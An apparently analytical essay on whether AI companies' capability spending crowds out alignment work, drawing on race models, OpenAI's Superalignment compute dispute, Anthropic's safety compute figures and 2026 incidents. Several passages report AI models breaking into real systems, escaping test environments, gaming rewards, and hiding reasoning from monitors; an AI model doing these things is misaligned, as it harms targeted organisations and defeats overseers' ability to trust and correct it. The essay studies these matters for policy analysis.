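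There are other explanations for the rise. Some investors may have bought shares because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The delay could also have been a sign that Anthropic's capabilities were well ahead. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a lot to give up without a comfortable lead. The delay would then resemble the R&D cuts that Aghamolla and colleagues studied, which only a healthy company could withstand. We can't tell these explanations apart from one morning's trading.

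Outsiders can hardly see the results of alignment work, and AI companies can't see them fully either. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. It later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

In the economic models, a manager knows what a hidden investment will bring, but outsiders don't. A chief executive who can't tell whether alignment work is succeeding may spend too little on it even with λ = 0, because its benefits are hard to compare with those of another training run.

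### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition between companies could leave alignment work with less time, as well as fewer staff and less compute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers in a race have less time to study the safety of AI systems at each level of capability, and have a reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capability.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

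A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

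Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain equals the loss when

s = µ/(en)

or the team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster.

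If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is c/2, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones, and the chance of disaster rises to one third.

If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could beat it by choosing slightly less than 0.2. With e = 1, the second team would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could catch up only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, and in the example the chance of disaster is 42%.

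The formulas give these chances of disaster for other values:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows nothing chooses a level of safety to suit average conditions. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can take few without risking its lead. When capability matters a lot, knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because two teams are more likely to be close together than all the teams are to be weak. It isn't always more dangerous, as the third row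 of the table shows.

Visible capability could lead companies to cut precautions even if no share price depended on it, because benchmark scores show them how close their rivals are.

The model assumes, rather than shows, that alignment competes with capability. Each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, so the model excludes precautions that also help a team build a better AI. It also leaves out short horizons. The teams care only about the final outcome, and they would cut safety just as much with λ = 0.

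### Later race models

The finding that information is dangerous doesn't hold in every race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is holding back. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they have no slower pace to maintain.

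*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Crowding out is unavoidable if the pool is fixed, because whatever goes to speed has to come from something else. That assumption fits experienced researchers in any one year better than it fits chips, which companies have been buying in rapidly growing numbers.

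*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which neglect of safety is at least partly hidden. Two teams choose in each round whether to pay for precautions, and they share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores precautions may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product. Careful development is slower and more expensive, as it is in a similar earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019).

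For example, suppose a careless team works twice as fast as a careful one. Against a careful rival, it gets two thirds of the market instead of half, so in any one round carelessness pays if the chance of being found out is below 25%. If precautions also cost a tenth of the market's value, the limit rises to 40%. These figures leave out the risk of disaster and the prize for finishing first. The model shows how hidden neglect can pay, but it assumes that exposure comes by chance and that outsiders don't infer anything from what a company spends.

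People behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do the same when they know their own capability. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choices. A real company can't easily respond to its rivals' alignment work, because it can't see how much they do.

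No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to treat AI safety spending as a signal, or as the hidden investment of a company that signals through capability. The nearest papers address different questions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a model developer and the firms that build products on its model. The firms bargain with the developer over fees, and both sides can pay for safety, but only the firms bear the cost of failures. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a similar pair of players, who invest in performance and safety subject to legal minimums. Bebchuk and Stole's result therefore applies to alignment only by analogy, and nobody seems to have worked it out formally for AI companies.

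### OpenAI's promise of compute

The best-documented conflict over compute took place at OpenAI. In July 2023, the company set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to this. He cited about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions.

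The team got its compute from a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between revisions, but according to Kahn's sources, managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware.

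Outsiders would have struggled to check the promise even with full access to OpenAI's records. Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute in 2023 and gave the team five. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate, five units would be less than 0.2% of the total after three years, yet OpenAI could still have kept the promise on this reading by giving the team the same five units each year.

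Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its work into wider research efforts (Goldman, 2024). Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

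The refused requests are good evidence that alignment competed with other work for chips, but weaker evidence that visible spending caused the refusals. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget, so internal politics may explain the change. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which fits crowding out better.

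Leike's complaint about products doesn't establish the motive either. A product can impress investors, but it also earns money, so even a manager with λ = 0 might have given it the chips.

Employees who left more recently have been just as critical. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches before resigning in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem lay deeper than specific rules. Robinson had produced some of the safety work that outsiders see most, so he was well placed to compare it with what they don't see. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month earlier, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

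People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, since contented employees seldom publish essays about their work. Some of OpenAI's critics may also have kept quiet, because until 2024 departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. These accounts agree that advocates for safety lost many internal arguments, but general criticism like Robinson's and Coxon's can't show whether visible spending was the reason.

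### How large is the safety share?

The most useful estimate is one Anthropic published in September 2026. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

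The table compares this with other figures that people quote as safety shares.

| Company and period | Figure | Share of what | How it was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, promise of July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by then, to be used over four years | No published method |
| OpenAI, Superalignment team | 1–2% | OpenAI's compute | Reporting by the New Yorker, for one team |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% | Compute for AI research in one week | By Anthropic, with dual-purpose work left out |
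| Anthropic, July 2026 | 12% | Compute for research carried out by AI in that week | By Anthropic, in the same way |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% | The inference compute that it monitors | OpenAI's estimate of the cost of monitoring |

These numbers can't be ranked because they don't all measure the same thing. Inference means running a model rather than training it, so OpenAI's latest figure is the compute used to monitor running models, not a research budget. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of all its compute this way, the monitoring would use 2% of the total. Reports of Anthropic's figures also differ. Ghaffary describes the 6–12% as computing resources for "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety research.

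If Anthropic's 6% applied to the $5.93 billion or more that it spent on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, safety would have received about $356 million. The real sum may be quite different, because the 6% covers only one week's research compute and safety work includes more than alignment.

A small share for safety doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows the optimal share. Nor does a falling share prove crowding out, because safety spending can grow even as its share falls. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the total quadrupled while safety's share fell from 12% to 6%, safety would still get twice as much as before. Safety's share of staff is unknown, because Anthropic has said how many people it is moving to safety work but not how many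 were already doing it.

Anthropic's numbers count slightly against one version of the argument. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that competition will push AI labour towards capability work, but in the sample week, safety's share of the research done by AI was twice its share of overall research compute. The data cover only one week, though, and a company can choose which week to publish.

Extra compute for safety also doesn't have to come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays better products. Gan finds that it is best to take the extra compute only from customers if finishing the frontier model would improve their services enough, and otherwise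 to take some from capability research as well.

In Gan's main example, customers give up compute, mostly in the early stages. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. Cutting capability research too would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point in either case. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody can yet measure. But the example shows that a company could increase both safety and capability research by giving customers less compute, though it may be reluctant to if it wants to show investors rising revenue.

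### Alignment that improves the product

The strongest reason to doubt that capability spending crowds out alignment work is that companies need some alignment work to sell anything. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A company that spends more on capability has more reason to pay for such work. In the model with one visible and one hidden investment, hidden spending rose with visible spending for the same reason.

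Customers now let models operate computers for them, which gives them even more reason to want models that respect instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra did so before launching it in September 2026. Misaligned outcomes fell to 3.4%, from 18.8% with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI advertised Astra as its best-aligned model yet.

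OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers tested whether the model could evade oversight, it began to detect the monitoring and changed its explanations. Customers may never notice that a model's explanations are unreliable, though they notice at once if it ignores instructions.

Some alignment work complements capability more strongly than other alignment work does. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, so companies will probably spend more on this work as they spend more on capability. Research into whether the model's good behaviour will last, or whether its explanations are honest, brings in much less revenue. If companies moved researchers from the second kind of work to the first, total alignment spending could rise while spending on the least visible part fell.

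Some of the less visible work does help capability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes flaws in the practice tasks Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. Some could be solved only by cheating, and others rewarded cheating by mistake. To see how much this mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it would give advice on bioweapons to satisfy an automatic grader. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

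Removing flawed tasks should make a model more capable too, because practising impossible tasks wastes compute. Even so, by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and people had to judge each one that its software flagged. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Capability work had fairly clearly outpaced alignment work, though Anthropic may have been doing more checking than ever.

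### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic made its own disclosure nine days later. If companies had been underspending on alignment because outsiders couldn't see that work, this sudden exposure should have led them to spend more on it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several expensive changes the company made. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release and held back its largest planned training run. It used to monitor only the uses of its models that it considered riskiest, but it now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. When it moved research to more secure systems, safety and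 alignment work went first, the opposite of what Superalignment's members had experienced. In September, it stopped the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning tasks. Outsiders learned about this late. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) revealed on 1 September that Anthropic had slowed some work. The reports could both be accurate, since a company can pause some tasks without pausing development. But a company slowing down mainly to impress outsiders would probably have told them sooner.

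Anthropic was correcting some hidden problems before outsiders knew about them. In its largest transfer of staff before the autumn, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Axios reported these moves together with the pauses, but according to Anthropic, the effort began in early April, three months before the incidents, so it is not evidence of a response to exposure. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. The freeze on practice tasks also began in April, and in February Anthropic had thrown away three days of training after it noticed a model gaming its rewards.

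That is evidence against the strongest form of the crowding-out argument, but it is weaker than it seems. Most of the reassigned engineers worked on security, and Anthropic would suffer if somebody stole its models, but it has less to lose from an alignment failure that harms other people. Also, the only account of these corrections comes from Anthropic, which published it after the incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful.

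The November transfers bear more directly on the crowding-out argument. Amodei said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. This supports the premise that alignment and capability compete for people, because the same researchers can evidently do both. It also shows that alignment can gain people at capability's expense. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, but he made it after months of public criticism and eleven days after the listing, when Anthropic also had its share price to consider.

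Visible harm seems to have influenced OpenAI more than public reports of a small safety budget. OpenAI had already closed the Superalignment team by the time the press reported in May 2024 that the team had been short of compute. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by promising to keep raising the level of safety work, but they wanted to emphasize testing current models over theory about future ones. In 2026, after models had attacked real companies, OpenAI delayed its most important training. Two episodes can't establish a rule, and OpenAI's models had become far more dangerous between them.

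Companies also fixed the problems that the incidents had exposed more thoroughly than those that remained hidden. Anthropic admitted that its spring security work had not covered tests run by other organisations, where the July failures happened, and it then wrote rules for those tests. It also added checks for the behaviour it had seen, but it says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult. An incident isn't necessarily evidence of neglect, though, because a company can spend the right amount on a hard problem and still fail.

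Failures can take months to become public. According to KTVU's timeline, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. During those four months, outsiders had no reason to demand a correction.

### Data that would distinguish the explanations

A company could neglect alignment work even if its leaders didn't care about today's share price, because the resulting harm can fall on people outside the company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* therefore measures this effect separately from impatience and competition between firms. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to know when alignment work falls and what makes it recover.

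| Explanation | When alignment work should fall | What should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders want to impress investors | Before the company or its executives sell shares | Audits of alignment work that investors trust |
| Chips and researchers are scarce | During large training runs | More chips and trained staff |
| Rivals are close behind | When a rival catches up | An enforceable agreement to slow down |
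| Harm falls on others | At no particular time | Legal liability for the harm |

Only the second row is crowding out in the strict sense. Trying to impress investors could cause crowding out by leading to extra training runs, but it could also keep alignment spending low without any extra runs.

The most important data would be each company's compute, broken down by use and published monthly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures like these and says independent evaluators inside the company will monitor them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every job run on their chips, including details such as its purpose, user and model, and let auditors check the log. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That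 may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research. But if it means 6% of all compute, the error could be as large as the entire share of compute Anthropic uses for safety.

Auditors would also have to agree on what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capability, because companies could otherwise relabel capability work. Their rule suits a limit on capability research. If it were used to measure neglect, though, the safety total would leave out alignment work useful to products, which is the part most likely to grow with capability spending. A separate category for dual-purpose work would solve this.

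Companies often sell shares around the time of large training runs, because the money pays for the chips. To separate the effect of investor pressure from that of scarce compute, researchers would need events that change only one of them. A late chip delivery makes compute scarcer without changing how much executives care about the share price. Executives have more reason to care about the share price as their shares near vesting, and boards usually set vesting dates years ahead, so the timing shouldn't depend on how scarce compute is. Concern about investors' opinion would be a likely cause if alignment's compute fell before those dates even when no large training run was under way, but scarcity would be the better explanation if it fell only when chips were late.
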